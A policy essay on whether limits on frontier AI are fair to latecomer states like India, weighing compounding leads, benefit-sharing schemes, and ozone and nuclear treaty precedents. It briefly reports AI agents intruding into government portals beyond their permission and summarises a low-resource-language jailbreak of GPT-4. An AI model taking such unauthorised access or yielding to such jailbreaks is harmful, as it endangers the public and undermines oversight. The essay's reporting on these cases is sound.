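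The ministry's reasoning implies that a limit on frontier AI alone would leave India's plans intact, but that depends on where the limit is set. By July 2026, India had allocated 9.3 million hours of processor time to its AI programme. Judging by DeepSeek-V3's final training run, a run at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 930,000 hours on similar chips, or a tenth of India's allocation. A run at the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would use almost all of it.

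India spreads its processor time over many projects, including 20 planned models. But Sarvam, one of the companies it supports, wants to build a trillion-parameter model. A ceiling as low as MIRI's could stop that project, even though the ministry does not consider India a frontier state, while one near the level of today's best models would not affect it for years.

Indian business leaders disagree about how much India needs to build frontier AI. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, doubts that a worldwide pause will happen and thinks India should not wait for one. But rather than try to match the tens of billions of dollars that others spend on frontier models, he would fund basic research across many sectors. A ban on the largest training runs would barely affect his plan.

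### Whether a lead in AI compounds

The World Bank groups AI with steam power and electricity, but AI, unlike a steam engine, can help design its own successor. It can write code and help run experiments, so a developer with a better model may build the next one sooner. The leader has the best model first, often before any customer sees it, so its research speeds up most, and its next model helps even more. On this argument, a country that only uses AI comes to depend on suppliers it cannot replace, and every year of waiting makes a later start harder.

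A leader's lead in capability can compound while the follower's lag in time stays the same. Suppose capability doubles every year, and a follower is six months behind on the same path. When the leader is at 100, the follower is at 71. Two years later the leader is at 400 and the follower is at 283. The gap has grown from 29 to 117, but the follower is still six months behind. The leader needs some further advantage, such as a growing share of the world's chips, for the lag to lengthen.

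The follower also learns from the leader. Let each country's capability grow through its own research at a rate *b* per month, and let the follower close a share *d* of the remaining gap each month by learning. The size of the gap, *g*, then changes according to

d*g*/d*t* = (*b* − *d*) × *g*.

The gap between leader and follower shrinks if the follower learns faster than AI accelerates research, and grows if it learns more slowly. With the follower's learning rate, *d*, at 0.1 per month, as in Gan's model of the American lead, the gap stays constant if capability doubles every 6.9 months. If capability doubles once a year, the gap halves in about 16 months. If capability doubles every four months, the gap doubles in nine to ten months.

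The units are artificial, because no test measures capability on a scale that would settle the matter. But the formula explains why latecomers care about distillation and open models. A control that reduces what they can learn makes *d* smaller and could make a closing gap widen.

Epoch AI's estimates do not show the lag growing steadily so far, either for open-weight models or for China. But a constant lag does not rule out compounding, because in the simple example above the lag stays at six months while the gap in capability quadruples.

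Latecomers also cannot be sure that the supply of open models will last. According to the World Bank, the share of new notable models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, and companies may decide to release fewer of them. A country that adapts Chinese or American open models relies on commercial decisions it does not control.

The World Bank says that the cost of using advanced language models has fallen considerably, which is good evidence that the gains from using AI can spread. But a low price does not help a buyer build a rival product, and a supplier or its government can still cut off access to a cheap model, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026.

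It is harder to say how much AI is already speeding up AI research. Amodei and Xue Lan both say this has begun. They are well placed to know, though Amodei runs a company that sells these systems. Neither has shown how much of the frontier's progress is due to AI. Epoch AI's estimate of the frontier's yearly gain doesn't settle the question either, because it is a two-year average and may hide a recent change. Even if AI writes code ten times faster, research will speed up by less if experiments still have to wait for chips.

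A lead can also compound without self-improving AI. The World Bank describes how skilled people attract companies and investors, who pay for more research and draw in more skilled people. It thinks this makes the frontier harder and harder for followers to reach. The British cotton trade once expected a similar advantage. In 1786 Joseph Smith and Robert Peel said that Britain's experience with its machines would protect it from competition even if foreigners obtained them. The French did build a lasting industry, but they had years of shelter from competition, and the machines they needed were cheap.

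A latecomer therefore has good reason to plan for a compounding lead, though nobody has shown that it must happen. If the country trains researchers and buys computing power it turns out not to need, it has wasted some money, but if it counts on buying AI from abroad and loses access, it may find that it has started too late. This is a reason to keep some ability to build and adapt models, but it does not require a country to build the world's most capable systems, which most could not afford anyway.

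### Income, bargaining power and security

A limit may reduce a country's income, bargaining power or security, and a small loss of one can come with a large loss of another. The table gives the likely effects on a country such as India, which has its own developers but none at the frontier. The entries are judgements based on the assumption that states obey the limit.

| Limit | Income | Bargaining power | Security |
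|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for everyone | Loses what stronger systems would have brought | Gains as its own models draw level | Gains, because rivals and attackers stop too |
| Low ceiling, existing systems exempt | Loses little at first | Loses, because it must keep buying the best systems abroad | Loses ground to states that keep stronger systems |
| Chip controls on latecomers | Loses if it cannot run or adapt models at home | Loses heavily | Loses heavily if a rival has the chips |
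| Ban on releasing strong open-weight models | Pays for what used to be free | Loses its main alternative | Faces fewer well-equipped attackers but has fewer tools for defence |

Countries that mainly use AI usually lose the least income when frontier development is limited, because they probably would not have had a frontier industry to profit from. Chip controls can cost them more, because adapting a model takes some computing power, and the World Bank expects adaptation to bring the biggest benefits. A British system for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 was much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. A tool for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20 per cent of nurses' photographs because of the lighting in their clinics. People who know local conditions can fix such problems without a frontier model, but they need chips.

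A country's bargaining power with an AI supplier depends on what it could do without that supplier. Suppose a frontier model is worth $100 million a year to a country's hospitals, and a free open-weight model is worth $80 million. The frontier supplier can charge at most $20 million a year, in money or political concessions, before the hospitals are better off switching to the free model. If the free model disappears and the next best choice is worth only $10 million, the supplier can demand up to $90 million. The hospitals could then be worse off even though they still have the same frontier model and no safety rule has taken it away. A model somewhat behind the frontier would prevent most of that loss, whether the country builds it or downloads it.

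South Korea's heavy-industry drive shows how much a state's security needs can differ from what would raise its income. Lane describes the drive as fundamentally about security. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop giving direct military support to its allies in Asia and the Pacific, just as North Korea was becoming more aggressive. South Korea had no arms industry. An adviser who told the government to import cheaper steel might have been right about income but would have overlooked its security reasons for wanting steel mills.

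Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, makes a similar argument about AI. Kumari quotes him calling it a "weapon system" and reports that he wants India to develop its own defences while it speeds up AI development. His company would benefit from such a policy, but the threat is real. According to the World Bank, hackers used Anthropic's Claude in December 2025 to attack Mexican government agencies and steal 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Many poor countries could not respond well to such an attack. Only six low-income countries have an emergency response team in the main international forum for such teams.

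A country needs skilled staff and dependable access to strong models to defend its computers, and it can have both without building frontier AI. A ceiling on the leading states might even protect it, since attackers would have weaker tools. Military rivalry is different because a country's security depends on its strength relative to its enemy's. A state whose hostile neighbour has better AI may be in danger even if its farmers and hospitals gain a lot from foreign models. India has such a neighbour in China. If a limit left China with the stronger systems, India could reasonably reject it, even if it cost India almost no income.

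## Sharing benefits and access as an answer to the charge

A latecomer might accept a limit on building frontier AI if the leading states gave it enough in return. Advocates of benefit-sharing propose offering it access to AI systems, computing power, income or skills. If a country could get what it wanted from frontier AI without building it, Chang's complaint about effect would be much weaker. The complaint about fairness would weaken too, because the leaders would be offering something in exchange for the restraint they ask of others.

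*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) distinguishes three reasons for sharing. It can help poorer economies grow, give them more control over their own technology, or advance the giver's diplomatic aims, such as winning partners for AI rules. A scheme that serves one aim may damage another. For example, free use of an American model could raise a country's income but also make it more dependent on the United States.

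### What the leaders could share

The table sets out five things that leaders could offer. The entries are judgements, and much depends on the terms.

| Benefit | Who would pay | What the latecomer gains | What it still lacks | Does sharing spread the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models | Developers, or governments that subsidise them | Working AI tools almost at once | Control over price and supply | Little if the developer keeps the weights, much more if it releases a dangerous model |
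| Computing power | Donor governments, chip owners or development banks | The means to train and adapt models | Engineers, electricity and replacement chips | Yes, unless someone limits the size of training runs |
| Income | AI companies and their shareholders | Money for any purpose | Knowledge of AI and control over it | Hardly, unless the recipient spends it on dangerous AI |
| Skills | Governments, universities and companies | People who can adapt and judge models | Chips, and jobs that keep those people at home | Somewhat, since the same skills can improve dangerous systems |
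| Capacity to test | Donors, or neighbouring states together | Its own view of whether a limit is justified | Early access to models, which developers control | A little, since some tests reveal how to misuse a model |

Use of models is the quickest benefit to share, but the offers so far have been small. Muğurtay (2024), in *The Janus-Face of Innovation*, notes that workers in developing countries who label data for AI companies pay the same price for advanced features as customers in rich countries. In 2024, the American government and several AI companies started a programme to narrow the gap. The State Department put their commitments at more than $100 million, which is less than ten cents for each person in Sub-Saharan Africa. Muğurtay calls such efforts embryonic and says that small grants and free API keys, which let software use a model over the internet, do not give developing countries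 what they need.

Sharing can also spread dangers that limits on frontier AI do not address. Muğurtay cites a count of 155 Chinese AI projects that 64 countries imported between 2000 and 2017, and he worries about governments using imported AI for surveillance. France and other rich democracies also export surveillance technology. He thinks the risk is greatest where the seller attaches no conditions and the buyer has weak institutions.

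Computing power gives a country more independence, and the amounts most latecomers want are cheap by the leaders' standards. India had allocated 9.3 million processor hours by July 2026, which would be worth about $19 million at $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed when estimating the cost of its training run. The real cost would be higher, because researchers also need salaries, data and storage, but a donor could easily afford to double India's allocation.

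The donor would have to decide where to put the chips. If they stay in an American data centre and Indian researchers use them remotely, the owner can check the size of each training run and stop a dangerous one. The owner can also cut the researchers off during a trade dispute. Chips in an Indian data centre would give India more control but would be harder for anyone else to inspect.

The capacity to test models costs even less and could answer part of Rwanda's complaint that few governments can judge a frontier model for themselves. Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, suggest that regional bodies such as the African AI Council pool their scientists. They advise these scientists to study questions such as how safely models behave in local languages, rather than copy the work of richer countries.

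The leaders need that testing too. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) got OpenAI's model to answer many harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu. Anyone with a translation program can exploit a weakness in Zulu, so it is a danger to everyone. Latecomers that test models would therefore be giving help as well as receiving it, which strengthens their claim to early access.

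### The Windfall Clause

Income-sharing redistributes some of the money from AI but not the technology itself. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues propose that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The donation rate depends on a company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

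| Part of the profit, as a share of gross world product | Share the company owes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion) and 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit. Shared equally among 10 billion people, that would be about $49 each. Nearly $300 a year would make a noticeable difference to a family of six in Congo, but the money would not give Congo an AI industry or any say over AI.

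Smaller profits would yield very little. If world output is $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $200 billion owes 1 per cent of the last $80 billion, or $800 million.

O'Keefe and colleagues present the low expected cost as attractive to companies. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060 and paying the same sum every year afterwards. Discounting future payments at about 10 per cent a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. A rate of exactly 10 per cent should give a cost closer to $1 billion, which is still small for a large company.

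The small chance of payment, decades away, makes the promise cheap for a company but a poor bargain for a latecomer, which would bear a definite loss now by giving up its plans to build frontier AI. The clause also fits badly with a ceiling that binds everyone, because the ceiling may prevent the breakthroughs that would produce windfall profits. Income-sharing makes more sense as compensation for limits that allow the leaders to carry on.

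O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be a better way to share the money. But their clause could pay people abroad, and it needs companies to agree rather than political majorities. Who would distribute the funds remains open, and companies might use accounting tricks to report smaller profits. *Democratising AI* (2023) gives a reason to regard such payments as more than charity, since AI systems owe much of their value to training data that people produced over centuries. Those people lived in every country, though the argument doesn't determine how much each country should get.

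### Sharing in exchange for limits

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes tying the benefits to limits. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. They would also use tools such as export controls on chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. A latecomer would have to choose between joining to receive the benefits and staying out with fewer chips, so its consent would not be entirely free.

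The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. Canada later supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed a group to tighten controls on such sales. Sharing the technology had spread the danger it was meant to contain, and the stricter rules also applied to countries that had done nothing wrong.

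Sharing AI chips or model weights carries the same risk. The risk is smaller when the developer keeps the model and sells or gives away access to it, but then the recipient learns less and depends more on the developer.

Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Voice and Access in AI*, treat a say in the rules and access to the technology as separate needs, and look for ways to meet both while also satisfying the security and commercial concerns of the leading states. In practice the two needs are connected. If a scheme's founders alone decide which systems are safe to share, they can later change the definition of "safe", and a member without a vote can lose its benefits without breaking any rule.

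### China's offer

China offers benefits without asking developing countries to give up frontier AI in return. On 16 July 2026 its foreign minister signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes as an independent intergovernmental body. WAICO's aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a report from RCC, a regional communications body.

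Twenty-nine states signed at first, and the number later rose to 38. The Business Times' *Waico*, an opinion piece, notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the first 29. Most of the countries that could share frontier models or the best chips are therefore not members, so China would have to supply most of what the organisation offers.

The day after the signing, President Xi promised developing countries three things over the next five years: 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars, centres for applying AI in partnership with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). A good storm warning can save many lives and does not require frontier AI. The training offer is modest, since each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries,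 would get between seven and eight places a year if China spread them evenly.

These promises would mostly help countries use AI. In October a spokesman went further, saying that every country has a right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (2026). Taken literally, that would commit China to helping other countries build AI. But Xi announced no chips or money for this purpose. The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all* reports that Beijing has set aside two trillion yuan, about $295 billion, for a domestic network of data centres over five years.

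Some recipients like the absence of limits. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the same conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning". *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that he wanted countries to be able to join the AI economy first. That order is reasonable for everyday uses, but a country that gained the means to build dangerous systems before it had any rules would worry its neighbours.

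By late November 2026, there was little evidence that support had arrived. In October, the spokesman said China had published a progress report on a 2024 plan to build AI skills and capacity abroad. He mentioned cooperation outcomes and specific cases but gave no figures for people trained, money spent or computing power supplied.

WAICO was still getting started. China was the first state to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Mchunu's newsletter post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) dates the news to the second week of November. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November but still had to notify China, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной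 организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree and may have confused the two.

At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports the request but no reply from China. If China supplied Iran with large amounts of computing power, the United States would almost certainly see this as spreading the danger.

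China's largest contribution so far is the open-weight models that its companies release independently of WAICO. That supply is uncertain, because Chinese officials have discussed the security risks of powerful models with companies including Alibaba, and one option was to restrict foreign access to the best ones. According to The Business Times, the talks were at an early stage and the officials planned no enforcement. Business Standard's *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* describes a growing tension between Beijing's promotion of open models and its concern for national security. If China restricted access, foreign users could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would soon fall behind newer ones.

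### What the United States and the UN offer

The main American scheme is a sales programme. An executive order of July 2025 called for exporting complete American AI packages, from chips to software, with government help on financing. This may suit a country that can pay. Washington also leads Pax Silica, which Business Standard describes as an initiative to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, but neither scheme compensates countries for accepting a limit.

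UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked in February 2026 for a global fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion. The largest American AI companies expect to spend that much on infrastructure about every day and a half. No government is bound to contribute to the fund.

### How the Montreal Protocol won over China and India

The best precedent for sharing in return for a global limit comes from the effort to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and solvents, and scientists found that these chemicals were destroying the layer. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

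Rich countries had used most of the world's CFCs. China and India used little per person, but their people were beginning to buy refrigerators, and both countries refused to join the Montreal Protocol. They argued that the countries that had caused the damage should pay for the remedy, and that the treaty would make them buy new chemicals from the Western companies that had profited from the old ones. This is close to the ladder charge, because rich countries wanted to ban a cheap technology after building their own industries with it.

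The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol already gave developing countries some help. Under Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years. It also encouraged aid but guaranteed no money, and China and India stayed out.

In London in June 1990, the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to create a fund. The United States had opposed new funding until shortly before the meeting, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. The final text therefore states that the fund does not determine arrangements for other environmental problems. The fund's budget for the first three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if more countries, chiefly China and India, joined. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992.

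The fund pays the agreed incremental costs of complying, such as the extra cost of making refrigerators without CFCs, rather than the whole cost of a factory. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so donors cannot outvote recipients.

The London amendment also made the bargain conditional. It states that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on the promised money and technology. A country that cannot comply because the help has not arrived may notify the treaty's secretariat. The members must then decide what to do, and in the meantime they may not start proceedings against that country for breaking the rules.

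The donors protected themselves by paying in stages. In 1999 the fund agreed to give China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC factories over about ten years. It released each instalment after checks that production had fallen as agreed, so neither side had to trust the other for more than a year or so at a time.

Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries ended nearly all their production and use of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. Every UN member has joined the treaty. Its Multilateral Fund had approved more than $4 billion by the mid-2020s, and the treaty's members agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

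Countries joined the Montreal Protocol to protect their trade as well as for the money. The treaty banned trade in CFCs with non-members and provided for bans on products containing them, so a country that stayed out would have lost export markets for its refrigerators. These sanctions were acceptable largely because a poor country could join without paying most of the cost.

### What AI lacks

CFCs had substitutes, and although some were not ready for sale in 1987, chemists knew roughly where to look for them. Families buying a refrigerator did not care which gas it used. Similarly, a country that wants AI for its hospitals may be content with a model built by someone else, but a defence ministry that wants systems as strong as its rival's has no substitute for them.

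CFCs and frontier AI are more alike in how few companies produce them. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter. DuPont eventually supported the phase-out because it expected to sell the replacements. Only a few companies build frontier models or the best AI chips, but under a ceiling on frontier AI, most of them would have no replacement product of equal value to sell.

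The largest American AI companies planned to spend about as much on infrastructure every two days in 2026 as the ozone fund approved in three decades. Donors could afford a much bigger fund for AI, but incremental cost would be hard to define. An engineer can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, whereas nobody knows what India would have earned from a frontier developer it never built.

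A ten-year delay would also work differently for AI. Damage to the ozone layer grew with total CFC emissions, so countries that used little could continue for a while without defeating the effort to protect it. But if a single AI system above a certain capability could cause a catastrophe, no country could safely be given ten extra years to build one. A delay could still apply to reporting duties or compliance costs.

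The ozone treaty also had an unusual advantage in detecting violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A secret training run releases no such chemical, so inspectors have to find the chips or get access to the data centre.

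### Promises that came late

In 2009, rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members include most of the donors, counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. The total passed the target only in 2022, when it reached $115.9 billion. Most of the public money came as loans. No donor had a fixed share to pay, so none could be held to account for the shortfall. Donors and recipients also had no agreed way to decide what counted, so they could argue over whether the promise had been kept.

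COVAX, an international programme to share COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth dose in mid-January 2022. Rich countries had reserved much of the early supply. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and India stopped most vaccine exports in March 2021 when infections surged at home. Deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November.

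India had a strong reason to put its own people first, and a leading AI state would probably do the same in a crisis. During a chip shortage or a cyberattack, its government might reserve computing power for its own hospitals and armed forces. A sharing scheme that works only when the donor has a surplus would fail when recipients needed it most.

### Access that the giver can withdraw

The main objection to benefit-sharing is that countries remain dependent on the giver if it can withdraw their access. The American order of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can cut off foreign users, and the Chinese talks about restricting models suggest that changing suppliers would not remove the problem. If access were withdrawn, a country that had given up its own developers in return for it would be worse off than one that had never joined, because it would have lost the ability to build a replacement.

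Yet the power to withdraw access is also a safety measure. If a model turns out to help people make biological weapons, its developer should be able to stop serving it, so a promise of access that nobody could suspend would be reckless. The difficulty is allowing withdrawals for safety while preventing a government from using them to win a trade dispute.

Providing benefits in advance would help the recipient, because a donor cannot take back skills that people have learned or money they have spent. But the recipient may then build what it promised not to. Providing them in instalments, as the ozone fund does, reduces the risk for both sides. A leading state could supply computing power year by year while inspectors confirmed that the recipient was keeping to the limit.

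Recipients are better protected against a sudden cut-off if they control the technology themselves. A government could hold a copy of a model's weights in its own data centre, or own the chips. But this works only for models that are safe enough to hand over, because a recipient that can run a model without the developer's permission can also remove its safeguards. One compromise is to give recipients permanent control of an older model and supervised access to the newest. If a dispute cut off the newest model, a hospital could then keep working with the older one, with some loss of quality.

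Recipients could also share control over decisions to withdraw access. A board with the ozone fund's voting rule could let a developer suspend a model immediately for safety reasons, but require a majority of suppliers and a majority of recipients to prolong the suspension. Suppliers would have to show the board their evidence, and some would refuse to do so on national security grounds.

Penalties could deter withdrawals of access that have nothing to do with safety. Suppose a leading state could win $300 million in trade concessions by threatening to cut a country off. If the leading state has left a deposit with a neutral bank, and arbitrators have a 50 per cent chance of awarding it to the country after a wrongful cut-off, the deposit must exceed $600 million to make the threat unprofitable on average. A fine alone would not always be enough, because a large state may care more about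 winning the dispute than about the money.

The ozone treaty suggests a stronger penalty, which is to suspend the recipient's obligations when the help stops. Under such a rule, a latecomer that lost its access without good reason could resume building frontier AI. Leaders who truly feared another developer would then have a reason to keep their promise, and if they refused the rule, others would have reason to doubt that fear. But the threat would be credible only if the latecomer had kept enough chips and trained researchers to start again, and carrying it out could make everyone less safe.

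## Binding the leading states as an answer to the charge

Benefit-sharing compensates latecomers for accepting a limit, but it does not require the leaders to accept one. A country that received cheap AI, computing power and a share of the profits could still object that it is unfair for the United States to exempt itself and build systems that latecomers may not.

Money can replace the income a latecomer would have earned from its own AI industry, but it does not reduce the danger from the leaders' systems. In the earlier example of two leaders and three less dangerous followers, most of the danger came from the leaders. A Kenyan minister who believed the warnings would have more reason to ask for limits on American companies than for a payment.

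Not every latecomer would insist on this. A government deep in debt might prefer the money. Slower progress at the frontier also makes people who only use AI wait longer for better models.

### Forms that restraint could take

A ceiling constrains the leaders first if governments set it at or slightly above the capability or training compute of the best existing system. The leaders would give up the stronger products they are building data centres to develop, and in time they would lose their lead. Outsiders could check a ceiling on training compute by counting chips. At the speed the MIRI drafters assume, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 11 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors who know how many chips a data centre holds can work out the largest training run it could have completed, then ask for records of how the chips were used. A ceiling on capability is harder to check because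 inspectors would have to test the models, and a developer could show them a weaker version.

The fairest rule for existing systems would let anyone build systems as capable as those others are allowed to keep. The ceiling would then match the best exempt system, and latecomers could catch up to it. Leaders would keep their products but lose their lead. More countries would have such systems, which is acceptable only if the systems are safe enough for many owners. If they are not, the leaders should explain why they should be allowed to keep theirs. The stricter alternative is to make owners switch off everything above the ceiling, but that would also cut off foreign hospitals and businesses that use those models.

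A rule that covers only products on sale would exempt new models that a company uses in its own research, which can happen long before it sells them. Those models might help the company build their successors faster. Ending that exemption would slow the leaders' research, and inspectors would need the company's internal records to check compliance. Military use would be even harder to check because governments rarely admit foreigners to classified data centres. Outsiders could estimate the size of a military programme from its chip purchases and electricity supply, but they could not tell what its systems do.

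States have sometimes agreed to destroy weapons they already owned. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, required owners of chemical weapons to declare and destroy them under international inspection. The United States finished in July 2023, more than ten years after the final deadline, and was the last state with a declared stockpile to do so. But armed forces had other weapons that served them at least as well as poison gas, and they may not believe they have such a substitute for frontier AI.

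If inspectors examined the leaders' data centres before anyone else's, the leaders would lose some secrecy. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Inspectors who learn how a data centre works may also learn how to copy or attack it. Under a plan by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would declare their compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only in audited clusters. If latecomers supplied some of the inspectors, they would gain evidence they could trust and staff who know how to collect it.

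Recent incidents show why outsiders should not rely on companies' own reports. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. OpenAI also failed to notice that its agents had got into websites of two American government bodies, and researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found those intrusions.

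An expiry date places little burden on the leaders until it arrives. Latecomers might agree to a ceiling for three years at a time, with their duty lapsing at the end of each term unless inspectors confirmed that the leaders had kept to the ceiling too. Anyone can check a date, but the agreement would also need to name who decides whether the leaders have complied. A state that meant to exceed the ceiling anyway could use the three years to stockpile chips.

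If latecomers had votes, the leaders would lose some control over their own industry. The ozone fund's double majority would stop either group from changing a ceiling alone, and every member could check the count. But a vote is less useful to a government that cannot judge the evidence. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, in Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, wants African governments to seek independent evaluators, money to train regulators, and a formal voice for countries without frontier laboratories. He also wants developers to prove in tests that they can suspend a system in an emergency.

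### The nuclear promise

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows the risk to latecomers of accepting precise duties in return for a vague promise. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to admit international inspectors. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, which amounts to an exemption for existing systems. In return, they promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. The treaty contains no timetable for disarmament and no penalty for failing to achieve it.

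The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave latecomers an expiry date to bargain with. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, after the nuclear states made further promises. Many other states now regard the nuclear states' promise to disarm as broken. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

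The nuclear powers can answer that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Much of that fall came from American and Russian decisions at the end of the Cold War, and the last treaty limiting both arsenals expired in February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has still benefited many states without the bomb by helping to keep their neighbours from getting one. But it set no deadline for disarmament, so these states could never point to a date on which the nuclear powers had broken their promise.

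### What the leaders had promised by December 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of its board oversee the results. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

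The accord does not bind the United States, and it binds the companies only morally, as Trump put it. It sets no penalties and does not limit how capable AI may become or how fast. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also provides no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Görgen objects that no public authority receives the audit reports. Neither the Kenyan nor the US government therefore has a right to see them.

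Companies are also writing their own rules. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create a standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would define, among other things, how developers report incidents. He complains that the rest of the world is absent from the meetings where leaders decide these matters. China Daily's comparison with a club fits this body better than it fits Amodei's proposal for coordination.

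The United States and China agreed in late September to hold a dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. Their wording is almost the same, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The two governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither announcement commits either country to slow down or to admit inspectors.

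In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes and not to let it act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, described Xi's remarks more generally, as a call to work together to keep AI under human control.

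If both governments put Bessent's version in writing, it would restrict the leading states' own military use of AI, which most proposals leave out. It would still be very hard to verify, because a commander can approve an AI system's choice without examining it. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

The broadest demand for restraint came from other countries. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want developers to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and evaluation it can trust. They also ask UN members to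 explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

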